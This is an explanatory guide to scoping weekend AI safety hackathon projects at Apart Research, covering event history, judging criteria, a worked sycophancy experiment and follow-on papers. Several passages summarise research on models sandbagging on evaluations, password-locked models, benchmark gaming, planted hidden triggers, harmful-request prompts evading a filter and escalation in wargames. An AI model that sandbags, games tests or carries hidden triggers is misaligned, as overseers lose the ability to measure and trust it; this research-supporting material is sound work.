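# Scoping an AI safety hackathon project so that it can be answered in 48 hours

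## What is an Apart Research sprint, and what must a team hand in?

Apart Research is a remote-first organisation that runs research events and training programmes in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its main events are sprints, which are weekend hackathons where small teams pick a question about AI safety, work on it for about 48 hours and submit a written report. Teams take part online or together at local sites called hubs. Judges score the reports, and the strongest teams may go on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks writing a research proposal, and then to the Fellowship, where they spend four to six months turning a proposal into a paper.

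In a November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research said it starts with a weekend sprint so that a physicist or engineer anywhere in the world can try safety research without leaving a job, and so that it can judge people by their work instead of their credentials. The report a team submits on Sunday is therefore also its application for further support.

### Origins and growth

The first event opened on 30 September 2022 under the name Alignment Jam. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. In the announcement, *Black Box Investigations Research Hackathon*, the organizers invited people to study language models as a cognitive psychologist studies a person, using only questions and answers. They took the idea from a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. They also wanted to test whether a hackathon could produce real research results, make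 participants more confident as researchers, and bring many newcomers into the field.

Fifteen people, working online and at one physical site, submitted seven projects after 44 hours. *Results from the language model hackathon* shows how small the questions were. Laura Paulsen, working alone, asked a model whether various actions were okay, wording each question once to invite a yes and once to invite a no. She did this for ethical and unethical actions, with and without a standard question-and-answer preamble, which made eight conditions. The wording strongly affected which actions the model approved. A team of four wrote 123 prompts that asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, for help with harmful acts. They rated 115 of the answers as dangerous, while OpenAI's filter flagged only 22.

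Apart later changed the name to Research Sprints. In *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, the organizers describe them as monthly hackathons for "fast-paced pilot experimentation". A pilot experiment is a small first study that shows whether a larger one is worth doing.

The events have grown since. In December 2022, Apart Research ran one on testing AI systems, online and in five places, with 34 participants and 11 projects. A sprint on AI manipulation in January 2026 had more than 500 participants and 70 projects from 26 countries, according to *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026). The Global South sprint of June 2026, with hubs across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, received 216 submissions, according to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026). By April 2026,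 Apart had run more than 55 events with more than 7,000 participants in total, according to *AIxBio Hackathon* by its head of operations (Alaa, 2026).

The number of projects is a safer measure of growth than the headcounts, which are not quite comparable. The December 2022 figure of 34 counts only people who submitted something, out of 63 who signed up. The January 2026 figure of 500 probably includes some people who never submitted anything, because earlier sprints capped teams at five or six members, and under that cap 70 projects would have at most 420 participants.

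### From sign-up to judging

The Global South sprint ran from 19 to 21 June 2026. People registered on Apart's website to take part remotely, or with one of 17 hubs to work in person. Some hubs were more selective than others. In Bogotá, 179 people applied for roughly 40 places, and the organizer, Gelves, asked every applicant which problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin. AI Safety México, which ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara, aimed at beginners, and 65 of its 106 registrants turned up.

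Talks came next. Some were online and open to anyone, such as Apart Research's *HackTalk* with Jasmine Li, a researcher who has worked on stopping models from gaming their evaluations. It was recorded and ran for 15 to 30 minutes, followed by questions. The weekend also opened with talks. According to the schedule on the Da Nang hub's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* page, participants there met for dinner at six on Friday, watched a virtual kick-off at seven, developed their research on Saturday and finished it on Sunday. The Mexican hubs added a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, which revealed early that many participants expected to ship a product, and the mentors had to steer them toward research.

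Participants then formed teams and chose one of the four tracks the Latin American organizers had agreed on: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI and AI governance. In Bogotá, Gelves had not published a list of who was coming or what they wanted to build, so team formation on Friday evening was confusing, and one strong participant dropped out partly because they had no way to find good collaborators. Esben Kran, Apart's former chief executive, has told other organizers that Apart tried several ways of matching people who arrive without a team. The best was to have them post ideas online beforehand and group themselves around those, while matching people by background worked less well.

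Help during the weekend depended on the hub. Bogotá's six in-person speakers stayed on as mentors, and three more people mentored online. The strongest technical mentors were among those online, and technical teams told Gelves that they had wanted more support in the room. Da Nang's organizers promised compute credits. Bogotá had none, and the venue's internet was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data and paid for their own GPU use. A team planning to run a large model would benefit from checking beforehand whether its hub provides compute credits and reliable internet.

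Of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá hub on Friday, 24 were still working on Sunday. About 15 presented at a showcase at eight that evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish their submissions. The reports then went to judges from safety organisations, universities and policy institutions in each region. Apart divided the six winning places by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Teams may not get detailed comments. *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, the invitation to the Montréal hub of the January 2026 sprint, commits the organizers to evaluating every project but does not guarantee written feedback.

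### The report and what goes with it

Each team in the Global South sprint had to write a report of 4 to 8 pages. Electric Sheep & Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the invitation to the Bengaluru hub, specifies a PDF that documents the team's approach, its results and their implications. The project behind the report could be a tool, an evaluation, a policy analysis or other research. In Bogotá, for example, one team compiled an open dataset of attacks by armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, and analysed what it meant for governance. Andres Mosquera, working alone, studied which steps in a language model's reasoning anchor social bias in its output.

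The report gradually became the centre of the event. In September 2022, teams only had to prepare a presentation of under five minutes, and could upload documents, notebooks and code as they worked. By January 2023, the organizers were supplying a report template. Kran considers a good template one of the most useful things an organizer can prepare, because participants spend most of their time in it and can learn from it everything a submission needs.

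Teams also submit code and data with the report if the project has any. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, who organized the biosecurity sprint of April 2026, asked for a short write-up "plus code and data if applicable". Code and a demonstration were optional at AI Safety South Africa's *Digital Minds Research Sprint*, a hub event on the preferences and possible welfare of AI models. A team with an experiment to report can be misled by the word "optional", because judges at many sprints have marked entries on whether someone else could rerun the work. Leaving out the code therefore probably hurts a benchmark, though it doesn't hurt a policy analysis.

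For the April 2026 sprint, the organizers planned to review all submissions for information hazards (details that would help someone cause harm) and to withhold from public release any code or data that would make misuse easier. They had already withheld an entry on these grounds in December 2022.

### The judging criteria

Alignment Jam (2023) set out five criteria for its January sprint on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network:

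- **ML safety:** how well the team argues that the result informs alignment and the understanding of neural networks.
- **Mechanistic interpretability:** whether the project contributes a new method or completely new results to that field.
- **Novelty:** whether the results are new, and surprising given what people expected.
- **Generality:** whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts.
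- **Reproducibility:** whether others can easily rerun the work, and would expect the same results.

Participants rated one another's projects from one to five stars on each criterion, and the judges picked four winners after seeing these ratings. The organizers of the first jam had used nearly the same list, with marks from 1 to 10. They were unusually specific about generality, for which a top score might mean a statistical test over 200 or more prompts.

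Kran later described a shorter set of three criteria, which Apart varies from event to event, using the example of a sprint on the security of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking their own actions). For the first, progress on the topic, judges considered whether they now knew more about detecting dangerous agents, protecting against them or building safer ones. Even a small finding earns marks here if other researchers can use it. For the second, AI safety, they considered whether the project solves a concrete problem, and whether a world with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be safer, "even marginally", if someone carried the project through to the end. A team earns marks here for explaining how its result would reduce risk. The third, methodology, covered careful execution, code that the judges could review, and results likely to hold beyond the cases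 in the submission.

For the April 2026 biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had more than 40 judges score novelty, impact, rigor and clarity of presentation. Novelty, which Kran's three criteria did not name, returns, and clarity is a separate criterion for the first time. Scoring clarity makes sense because the organizers expected over 100 teams, and a judge with many reports to read will give little credit for a result that is hard to find.

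These criteria do not all favour the same project. Suppose a team measures sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, in one model with 200 prompts. By Sunday the team can have a clear measurement and a repository that reproduces it, but no evidence about other models or superintelligence. The safety criterion is easier to meet than it looks. Under Kran's wording, judges imagine the finished project and accept a marginal gain, so a sound argument can be enough. Generalization is harder to show because it requires a second model or dataset, and either takes hours that the team could have spent checking the first result. Adding prompts is usually quickest, but it only shows that a result holds across wordings.

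Judges can credit a project's idea separately from its evidence. In a comment in *Automated Sandwiching and Quantifying Human-LLM Cooperation*, a judge assessed a project in which a language model stands in for a human overseer. The judge found the topic highly relevant and the idea novel but the results "a bit weak", and thought more comprehensive experiments could turn the project into a research paper.

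A project can be novel without being rigorous. In December 2022, the judges gave an honorable mention to a benchmark of how well language models withstand bad training data. The team trained models further on wrong answers and recorded how far performance fell. A reader then pointed out that a model which answered "42" to everything would get a perfect score, because it cannot learn anything. The reader proposed training on both poisoned and genuine data and comparing how much the model learned from each. An entry like this could do well on all five of the early criteria, because none of them covered whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The criteria "methodology" and "rigor" let a judge take that objection into account. A project also did not have to be wholly new to please the judges that December. They praised another team, which had planted hidden triggers in language models,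 for replicating so many earlier papers.

### Why the event lasts a weekend

Kran advises organizers to make events about two days long. An event that runs past the weekend puts off people who have only the weekend free, because they expect to lose the main prize to competitors who can keep working on weekdays. Kran also found that people given three weeks spend much less total time on a project than people given a single weekend. Kran says prizes could change this, but calls the effect very predictable.

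Apart wants an original pilot study that can stand on its own, and one day is too short to produce one. The few one-day events it hosted never worked very well except for brainstorming. This account comes from the experience of an organizer who had watched many of these events, and no figures or controlled comparison support it.

Kran also says that teams often have no working code on Sunday morning, and sometimes not even an idea, yet still submit a project by the deadline that wins the top prize. According to Kran, these teams have spent the time trying out and discarding ideas, and find nothing promising until about eleven on Sunday. Participants in the first jam worked 17 hours on average. If either pattern is typical, the work that ends up in the report has to fit into far less than 48 hours.

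## How do you cut an idea down to a question that a weekend can answer?

Seventeen hours of work is about enough to test one claim, but many people arrive with much larger plans. Scoping a project is mostly a matter of leaving things out while deciding what question it will answer and which models, data and comparisons it will use.

### Why first ideas are too big

AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* says many participants in the June 2026 sprint arrived with an "industry MVP mindset" (an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that customers can use). Mentors steered these teams toward research on the first day and stayed available all weekend. The organizers credit that availability with helping teams refine their research questions "instead of settling for demos".

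A research question needs a comparison, because a demo only shows that something worked once. Suppose a team wants to build a legal assistant that doesn't invent court rulings. A mentor could ask how often the underlying model invents rulings on 50 fixed questions, and whether the team's add-on lowers that number. The team still builds the add-on, but it can skip the login page and stop once the add-on handles those 50 questions. Daniel Hernández, a mentor in Guadalajara, described teams that built working prototypes and, by the final presentation, could explain where their solutions broke and what they had assumed.

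Organizers' announcements probably encourage big ideas. *AI Manipulation Hackathon* invited people to build "real-world monitoring tools" that catch manipulation in deployed systems. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* advertised a weekend of building "technical tools for International AI Governance". This language suits an announcement, which has to cover a whole field and attract hundreds of people, but it makes a poor project brief. To monitor manipulation in deployed systems, a team has to define manipulation, obtain real conversations, label them, build a detector and find something to compare it with before it has any result to report.

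The term "MVP" is harmless by itself. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the reports that sprint teams submit "research MVPs". A team can also test one small part of a large problem and describe the whole problem in its report's introduction, where judges look for relevance to safety.

### Five steps

The steps below combine advice from several people, and the author chose their order. Some of the advice comes from outside Apart's sprints but concerns projects of about the same size. In *Alignment project guidance*, BlueDot Impact asks people taking its AI safety course to spend at least four hours a week on a project for four weeks. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives applicants for supervision a research task of about 12 hours, with a maximum of 20. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda calls the task a fairly realistic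 simulation of research.

1. **Name one claim.** According to Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, a good paper makes one to three specific new claims. One is plenty for a weekend. BlueDot Impact tells participants to write down a single primary deliverable and ask themselves, "could I make this simpler?" If a team can't choose between claims, it can borrow an exercise from a research course at Stanford, where students identify the riskiest unanswered question in their project each week and separate what is core to answering it from what is peripheral. The peripheral work can wait until after the weekend.

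2. **Choose one behaviour, one or two existing models and one existing dataset.** BlueDot Impact gives the example of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. A participant curious about how this works across many kinds of task should first get it working on a single task, with one small and one large open model. More tasks, more models and other training methods come later, if at all. A policy team could make a similar cut by taking one obligation in one law and checking it against what two companies publish.

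3. **Fix the comparison, and the result that would count against the claim.** Nanda wants applicants to gather evidence both for and against a hypothesis. A team should write down before the main run which result would mean yes and which would mean no. Afterwards it is easy to find a reading of the numbers that supports the original idea.

4. **Run a tiny version first.** Ten questions are enough if they go through the whole process, from the prompt to the final chart. BlueDot Impact asks its participants for rapid tests before they commit to an idea. In BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, applicants must also estimate what their experiments will cost, and can begin with ones that fit on the free processor in Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser.

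5. **Set a time to stop experimenting and write.** Nanda allows applicants up to two extra hours for an executive summary alone, and tells them not to rush the write-up. A sprint report of 4 to 8 pages needs longer, so with a deadline late on Sunday it would be sensible to stop experiments around midday. Late improvements are a particular danger. In Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, the organizers warn teams extending a sprint project that if they add methodological improvements they are likely to "out-scope" themselves, and those teams have about two weeks.

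An organizer who hosted two early jams in Budapest suggests that newcomers follow milestones that fit these steps. Teams list three to five ideas from the starting resources, pick one, write a short proposal and present it to others for feedback before they begin. Halfway through the weekend, they present their progress and their plan for the remaining time.

### A worked example

A hypothetical team starts with the question "Do chatbots flatter users?" "Flatter" could mean praising bad essays, agreeing with political opinions or giving in on facts, and each would need its own data and scoring method. The team picks giving in on facts because a computer can score it, and narrows the question to "Does a model abandon a correct yes/no answer more often when the user asserts the wrong one confidently than tentatively?"

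Each question goes to the model in three conditions. If the correct answer is yes, they might look like this:

| Condition | What the user adds to the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Tentative | "I think the answer is no, but I'm not sure." |
| Confident | "I'm certain the answer is no." |

The neutral condition identifies the questions that the model gets right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the same basic design. It takes multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly and adds one sentence endorsing a wrong option. Leaving out questions that the model first got wrong matters because models switch answers more often on those, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports. A model that drops a shaky guess may be acting reasonably, so including such cases would make sycophancy harder to measure.

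The team also has to decide how to count hedged replies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts cases where a model moves from a correct answer to uncertainty separately from cases where it adopts the user's wrong answer. For a weekend project, it is simpler to require a one-word answer and report how often the model refuses to give one. In that study, models moved from correct answers to uncertainty less often with reasoning switched on, so the team should use the same reasoning setting throughout.

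An experiment with 200 questions, three conditions and two models needs 200 × 3 × 2 = 1,200 model calls. The 200 should be questions the model gets right. If it gets 80% right, the team has to start with 250, which adds 100 calls in the neutral condition across the two models.

Suppose a model gives in about 30% of the time. If the team asks 200 questions in each condition and treats the conditions as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the confident and tentative conditions is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 9 percentage points. Shrinking it to 5 points takes about 645 questions per condition, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

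The margin of error determines which answers the team can give. A team that only cares about differences of 10 points or more could count a result as yes if the whole range of error lies above zero, and as no if the whole range lies below 10. With a margin of 9 points either way, a measured difference above 9 means yes, one below 1 means no, and anything in between is inconclusive. With a 5-point margin, both cutoffs are 5, so there is no inconclusive range between them.

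Pairing the questions can achieve much the same without more calls. The team asks the same 200 questions in both conditions. A model is easier to talk out of its answer on some questions than on others, so many answers will flip in both conditions and contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose the model changes its answer on 70 questions in the confident condition and 50 in the tentative one, with 45 questions in common. Then 25 flip only in the confident condition and 5 only in the tentative one. The difference is 20 questions, or 10 points, and the paired margin is 1.96 × √(25 + 5 − 20²/200) / 200, or about 5 points, compared with almost 9 if the team treated the same data as independent. Pairing would gain nothing if the two wordings affected unrelated questions, and the team won't know the overlap until it has run some of them.

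The team should search for earlier work before doing any of this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) already includes "I think the answer is" and "I insist the answer is" among its prompts, with two phrasings of each. *SWAY* (2026) lists several other experiments on how models respond to pressure and wording. The team could reuse the phrasings, but it would have to present its project as a replication or add something, such as newer models or another language.

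### Starting from someone else's code

Reusing code saves more time than almost any cut to the question. According to Kran, the starter code that organizers provide should let a participant produce a project worth submitting by cloning a repository and typing two commands, or by working through a notebook. Small adjustments then make the project original. For some early interpretability sprints, Apart built a full collection of videos and notebooks, partly with Nanda's help.

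Kran says that Apart rarely if ever sees teams submit the template unchanged, because participants can rearrange the pieces into a strong research project of their own. The judging criteria probably discourage it too, since an unchanged template would score badly on novelty. In the worked example, a team with a working sycophancy test would only have to change the sentence that the user adds and how it compares the results.

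Starter code can also contain mistakes. Before changing anything, a team should run the code as supplied and check that it reproduces a known result. Doing this on Friday evening leaves time to choose other code if the check fails.

### Choosing early and changing your mind

Kran says participants use the weekend most efficiently if they start it knowing their idea, their teammates and the report format. That seems to conflict with Kran's account of prize-winning teams that had no project idea on Sunday morning.

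The late winners are weaker evidence for waiting than they look. Kran saw late starters win, but doesn't say how many others had no idea on Sunday morning and submitted something poor or nothing. The winners had also been testing ideas since Friday, so by Sunday they knew which tools worked and had ruled out some ideas. Nanda tells newcomers that researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. So a team should probably arrive with an idea and test it early enough to replace it if it fails.

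Nanda has a rule for when to drop an idea, meant for projects of one to five days. A team that has learned nothing after two hours should try another approach, and after two or three failed approaches it can pick another problem. Three failed approaches would take six hours, about a third of the time participants in the first jam worked. On that schedule, a team would drop a bad idea by Saturday afternoon or evening.

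BlueDot Impact is stricter, telling participants to commit to one idea, consider changing it only if early research turns up a serious obstacle, and avoid major changes once the project is well under way. An obstacle that appears later may be worth reporting in itself, because explaining why something is harder than it looks can help the next person who tries.

Most reasons to drop an idea will show up in the tiny version. In the worked example, the model might give in on none of the first 20 questions or on all of them, which would hide any difference between the conditions. Harder questions or another model might fix that. If the team can't get the data, or two members disagree about how to score the same replies, it should choose a different question. If the full experiment finds no difference, the team shouldn't drop the idea as long as the margin of error is small enough to conclude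 that the answer is no. From Saturday night onward, shrinking the project is usually safer than replacing it.

### Compute and coding agents

Apart Research said in its November 2025 appeal to donors that each hackathon team receives $400 in free compute from Apart's partners. A team can't count on this, because seven months later the Bogotá hub had no credits, according to its main organizer.

For many projects, $400 is far more than enough. BlueDot Impact's guidance for its 2024 course put the cost of having a small commercial model read and write a million tokens (short pieces of text) at $1.50. If each of the 1,200 calls in the worked example used 150 tokens, all 180,000 tokens would cost well under a dollar. Having the model write out long reasoning would multiply that cost. Projects that train models or look inside large ones need more money. BlueDot Impact quoted $4 an hour for an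 H100, a high-end AI chip, so $400 buys 100 hours on one chip or half a day on eight.

Getting access can take longer than a weekend. BlueDot Impact warns that OpenAI's programme for researchers takes a few weeks to respond and that universities often take a few days. A team that isn't sure it will get credits in time should have a version of the project that runs on a laptop or a free service.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run programs from instructions in ordinary language, speed up the tiny version most. Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to build a clumsy test of each new idea or ask a student to run one, and who now gets a first answer "basically for free, in terms of human effort". An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but it can't speed up a long training run. The researcher still needed a few days of GPU time, which a sprint team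 doesn't have.

Coding agents should make it easier to drop ideas, because a team can quickly code two or three on Friday night and keep the one that shows an early result. They also make it easier to add a fifth model and six more conditions, and someone has to check all of them. For a team with a good agent, scope is probably now limited by how much the team can check rather than how much it can code.

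That checking is hard to delegate to an AI. In *The serious people are in War Mode*, a fellow who spent January to March 2026 at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes repeated problems when delegating research tasks to Claude. The problems looked like flukes until late in the programme, and the fellow plans to have Claude ask another company's agent for review. A weekend team has much less time to notice such a pattern. Nanda strongly recommends using language models for research but holds applicants responsible for the quality of their code and writing.

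The team also has to choose the question itself. An agent can propose twenty versions, but the team has to defend one to the judges and know what a negative answer would mean. To check the result, members can read 30 or so raw replies and compare their own scores with the program's. In the worked example, the correct answer might be no while the user insists on yes. If the model ignores the request for one word and replies "No problem, you're right, it's yes", a program that looks only at the first word will record that the model kept its answer.

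## What happens to a project after the weekend?

After the judging, Apart Research emails some teams an invitation to continue. A team that wants a place in the Studio then has 13 to 15 days to turn its report into a polished blog post. Everyone who hopes to join fills out a form, Apart's staff send comments, and the team makes its final edits and publishes. Apart tells teams they have no obligation to continue after that.

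### The first two weeks

Apart expects the blog post to be a "meaningful improvement" on the weekend report. Part of the work is to cut jargon, improve the plots and add a diagram of the method. The harder part is to find the most similar earlier work and explain how the project differs from it and why nobody has done what the team proposes. A weekend leaves little time for reading, so some teams will probably discover at this stage that somebody has already done it, which is better than finding out several months into a Fellowship.

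Apart suggests running the experiments with more samples, analyzing the uncertainty and looking more closely at the existing results, then discussing limitations and open questions.

Apart warns against improving the method at this stage, probably because a team could reach day 13 with a better method but no result. In the hypothetical sycophancy project, running 645 questions instead of 200 uses the same code and makes the same result more precise. But if the team switched from one-word answers to free-form replies, it would need a new way of scoring, which it would have to check against human judgment. It would also have to rerun the weekend's experiments because the old numbers would no longer be comparable with the new ones.

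### The Studio and the Fellowship

Apart Research selects people for each stage based on what they produced in the previous one. In its November 2025 appeal, it said that many recent Studio proposals had gone straight into workshops at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, as short papers. The goal of the Fellowship is a full conference paper.

A Studio place costs Apart about $1,000 per participant and a Fellowship place about $5,000, and Apart's partners contribute free computing worth at least as much again. Apart said $12,500 pays for a hackathon with 300 or more people, or about $42 each. One Fellowship place costs as much as about 120 sprint places, which helps explain why Apart takes so few people forward. The Studio supported 45 hackathon participants between December 2024 and November 2025. Apart sees people leaving after a sprint or the Studio as a strength of the design, since they leave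 with research experience and something to show for it. The costs are averages from a fundraising appeal, and Apart expects additional places to cost less.

Apart ran only the Fellowship at first and added the Studio in late 2024. The three projects described below all began before the Studio existed.

### From a sprint to a conference poster

Apart tried a quicker route with the manipulation sprint of 9 to 11 January 2026. According to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, it coordinated the sprint with the organizers of a workshop on AI manipulation in Paris. The top teams were invited to present posters there on 26 February, less than seven weeks after the sprint began.

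The organizers thought the format worked well and proposed repeating it after the April biosecurity sprint, with three posters and a talk at CyberBio26, a workshop on security in biotechnology. They also planned to invite top teams to the Apart Fellowship or a sponsor's similar programme. A poster probably suits a narrow but complete result, because the team can present it without months of further experiments and hear from specialists who know the prior work.

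### Had GPT-4 seen the test?

Jacob Haimes recorded the team's meetings during a sprint on model evaluations in November 2023 and released them as episodes of the podcast Into AI Safety. By the second meeting, according to the show notes, the team had done some preliminary experiments and was ready to hear two pitches. One was to extend work on password-locked models, which show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. The other was to write new questions to match an old public test, so that no model could have been trained on them. The first pitch took 18 minutes and the second 11. The team then went over preliminary results and next steps, and began its recap 41 minutes after the meeting started.

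The team submitted the second idea and won first place. Their project used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets* (Haimes, Philippon and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4's high score on TruthfulQA would carry over to questions that developers had never seen. The team reused the 100 questions in the test's misconceptions category and wrote 24 similar ones by hand, starting from published lists of misconceptions. They had GPT-4 write another 99, then discarded 27 of these so that davinci-002, a model older than the test, would score the same on the remaining 72 as on the original 100.

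| Model | Original questions | Handmade | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93% | 75% | 93% |

The team concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed the test, but called this conclusion weak. The newer GPT-4 matched its public score on the questions that GPT-4 had written, but fell 18 points short on the handmade ones. The team judged this gap not statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a probability of about 2% that a gap this large (93 out of 100 against 18 out of 24) would arise by chance. The handmade questions may have been harder, though, and 24 questions are too few to be conclusive.

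GPT-3.5 scored 24 points higher on the questions GPT-4 wrote than on the originals, so matching the sets on one old model had not made them equally hard for newer models.

About eleven months later, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, reached the opposite answer. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones, and the largest gap among the 20 models they tested was 16 points. This time people wrote every question, and the new set had to pass four checks:

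- **Difficulty:** three models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
- **Meaning:** a numerical comparison of the sentences had to show no significant difference between the sets.
- **Machine guessing:** a language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- **Human guessing:** people who saw two original questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

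Passing all four took a lot of expert time, and the team covered only one part of one benchmark.

A project that reuses a dataset also inherits its faults. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, and advised people to stop using it. This makes any TruthfulQA score harder to interpret. The flaw would cast doubt on the gap between the two sets only if the new questions lacked the patterns that give away the old answers. The four checks might not have caught that difference.

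### Can noise expose a model that is holding back?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, as when a model hides a dangerous ability during a safety evaluation. In June 2024, five people at a sprint on detecting deception tried to expose it by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability, which raises the score.

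The team used two existing open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small, and found this rise in both. Cameron Tice, a recent biology graduate who was leading an AI safety project for the first time, estimated that the work took around 40 hours, more than twice the average at the first jam.

The project then became a workshop paper, *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment*, for which the team tested models of several sizes on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Some models had instructions to sandbag, and others had learned to do it through extra training. The team also built a classifier that uses the effect to flag sandbagging. The work reached the main track of NeurIPS 2025 as *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025), about a year and a half after the sprint.

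A participant in ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, has since reproduced the main effect. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* describes the test, which used a much smaller model and school-level maths problems. The hidden ability appeared with only some random draws of noise, so an evaluator would need to try several. One draw that revealed no hidden ability would be poor evidence that a model is honest.

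### Do language models escalate conflicts?

*EscalAItion*, which Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues produced at a sprint on multi-agent safety in October 2023, had language models play the leaders of rival states. The team could reuse existing models and published theories of conflict, but they had to build the game, including the country profiles and a list of actions ranging from sending a message to launching a nuclear strike.

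The team's biggest difficulty was deciding how much escalation was too much. They thought the best test would be to have people play the same game, but they had no human players. They then looked for historical figures on how often international conflicts turn violent, and found none in the time they had. So they gave another language model a scoring guide based on the research literature, with point values they chose themselves. The models playing the game tended to escalate, especially after a random event such as the shooting down of a foreign drone. The team called its results "illustrative proofs-of-concept".

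Three months later, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presented a rebuilt version of the experiment. It ran five models through three starting scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 150 games. Instead of using a language model as judge, the team scored the games on a fixed scale, which gave each of 27 possible actions a severity level worth between −2 points (de-escalation) and 60 (nuclear attack). They checked the results against two other scales and varied the prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The weekend team had planned to approach experts at Stanford the week after the hackathon, and Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist there, was a co-author of the paper.

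Repeated games let the team separate firm findings from weak ones. All five models escalated significantly at the start. Average scores also rose from beginning to end, but most of those increases were not significant. GPT-4 took no nuclear action in any scenario, while GPT-3.5 occasionally did in all three. The study still lacked the human comparison that the weekend team had wanted most, although it cited earlier wargames with human players. Rivera and colleagues published the paper at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

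Later studies disagree about how general the finding is. In King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which covers newer models including GPT-5.2, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. League and Dawson (2026) expected something similar from their game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, but the two nuclear-armed states avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Such different results suggest that scenario design matters a great deal, and a weekend team has time to try only one or two scenarios.

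### What the papers changed

All three teams kept their research question from the weekend. Two changed how they measured the answer. Haimes's team dropped the machine-written questions, and the wargame team dropped the machine judge. The sandbagging team mostly broadened its tests, though it also added a classifier.

This looks like the methodological work that Apart warns against, but that warning applies to a deadline of about two weeks. The wargame team spent three months on its changes, and Haimes's team spent most of a year. A team can follow the advice by describing the better method in its blog post and leaving the work for later. Both weekend reports did something like this. Haimes's team wrote that a larger dataset might reveal a gap, and the wargame team wrote that it needed experts to check its scoring. The wargame team also listed 15 ideas, including blurry images as input and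 prompts in other languages. Its paper covered only some of these, such as comparing more models and testing one without safety training.

Eleven of the 13 people who wrote the three weekend reports also co-wrote the later papers, and every team gained members. The two who did not continue were among Haimes's three teammates, and five new people joined that team. All three projects succeeded, but abandoned projects leave fewer traces, so these cases can't show how likely a new team is to get this far.

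### Do hackathon projects usually continue?

Research on other hackathons suggests that many participants intend to continue their projects but often don't follow through. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a study of five teams in which about 70% of members said they intended to continue. The study describes two projects that did continue, both with other groups. One group had already been planning similar software, and the other saw the project as an addition to its existing product. The groups learned of the projects mostly from presentations after the event. One person estimated that a project needed another month of work to be really usable.

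*How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, warns that most participants may not want to continue, or may lose interest quickly. It advises organizers to find and support those who do want to continue. Apart's invitation and two-week deadline do roughly this, because a team that has lost interest is unlikely to finish the blog post.

*The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) reports that other projects reuse some hackathon code, though sometimes very little of it. In one project whose code the researchers classed as reused, the team created 177 file versions during the event. Other projects later used two of them, one containing code and one containing data. The researchers suggest that teams should write less code and focus on a specific use, such as one involving an existing dataset. Haimes's team did something close to this with TruthfulQA.

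Counting reused files would miss much of what matters in a research sprint, where another team might take only the question or the experimental design. The survey in *One-off Events?* (2022) covers this by asking participants whether they later reused ideas from the hackathon. Evidence from companies may also not apply well to volunteers who have no product team to hand their work to. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) highlights an earlier review's call for studies that follow hackathons over time and for research on how projects continue in universities and non-profits.

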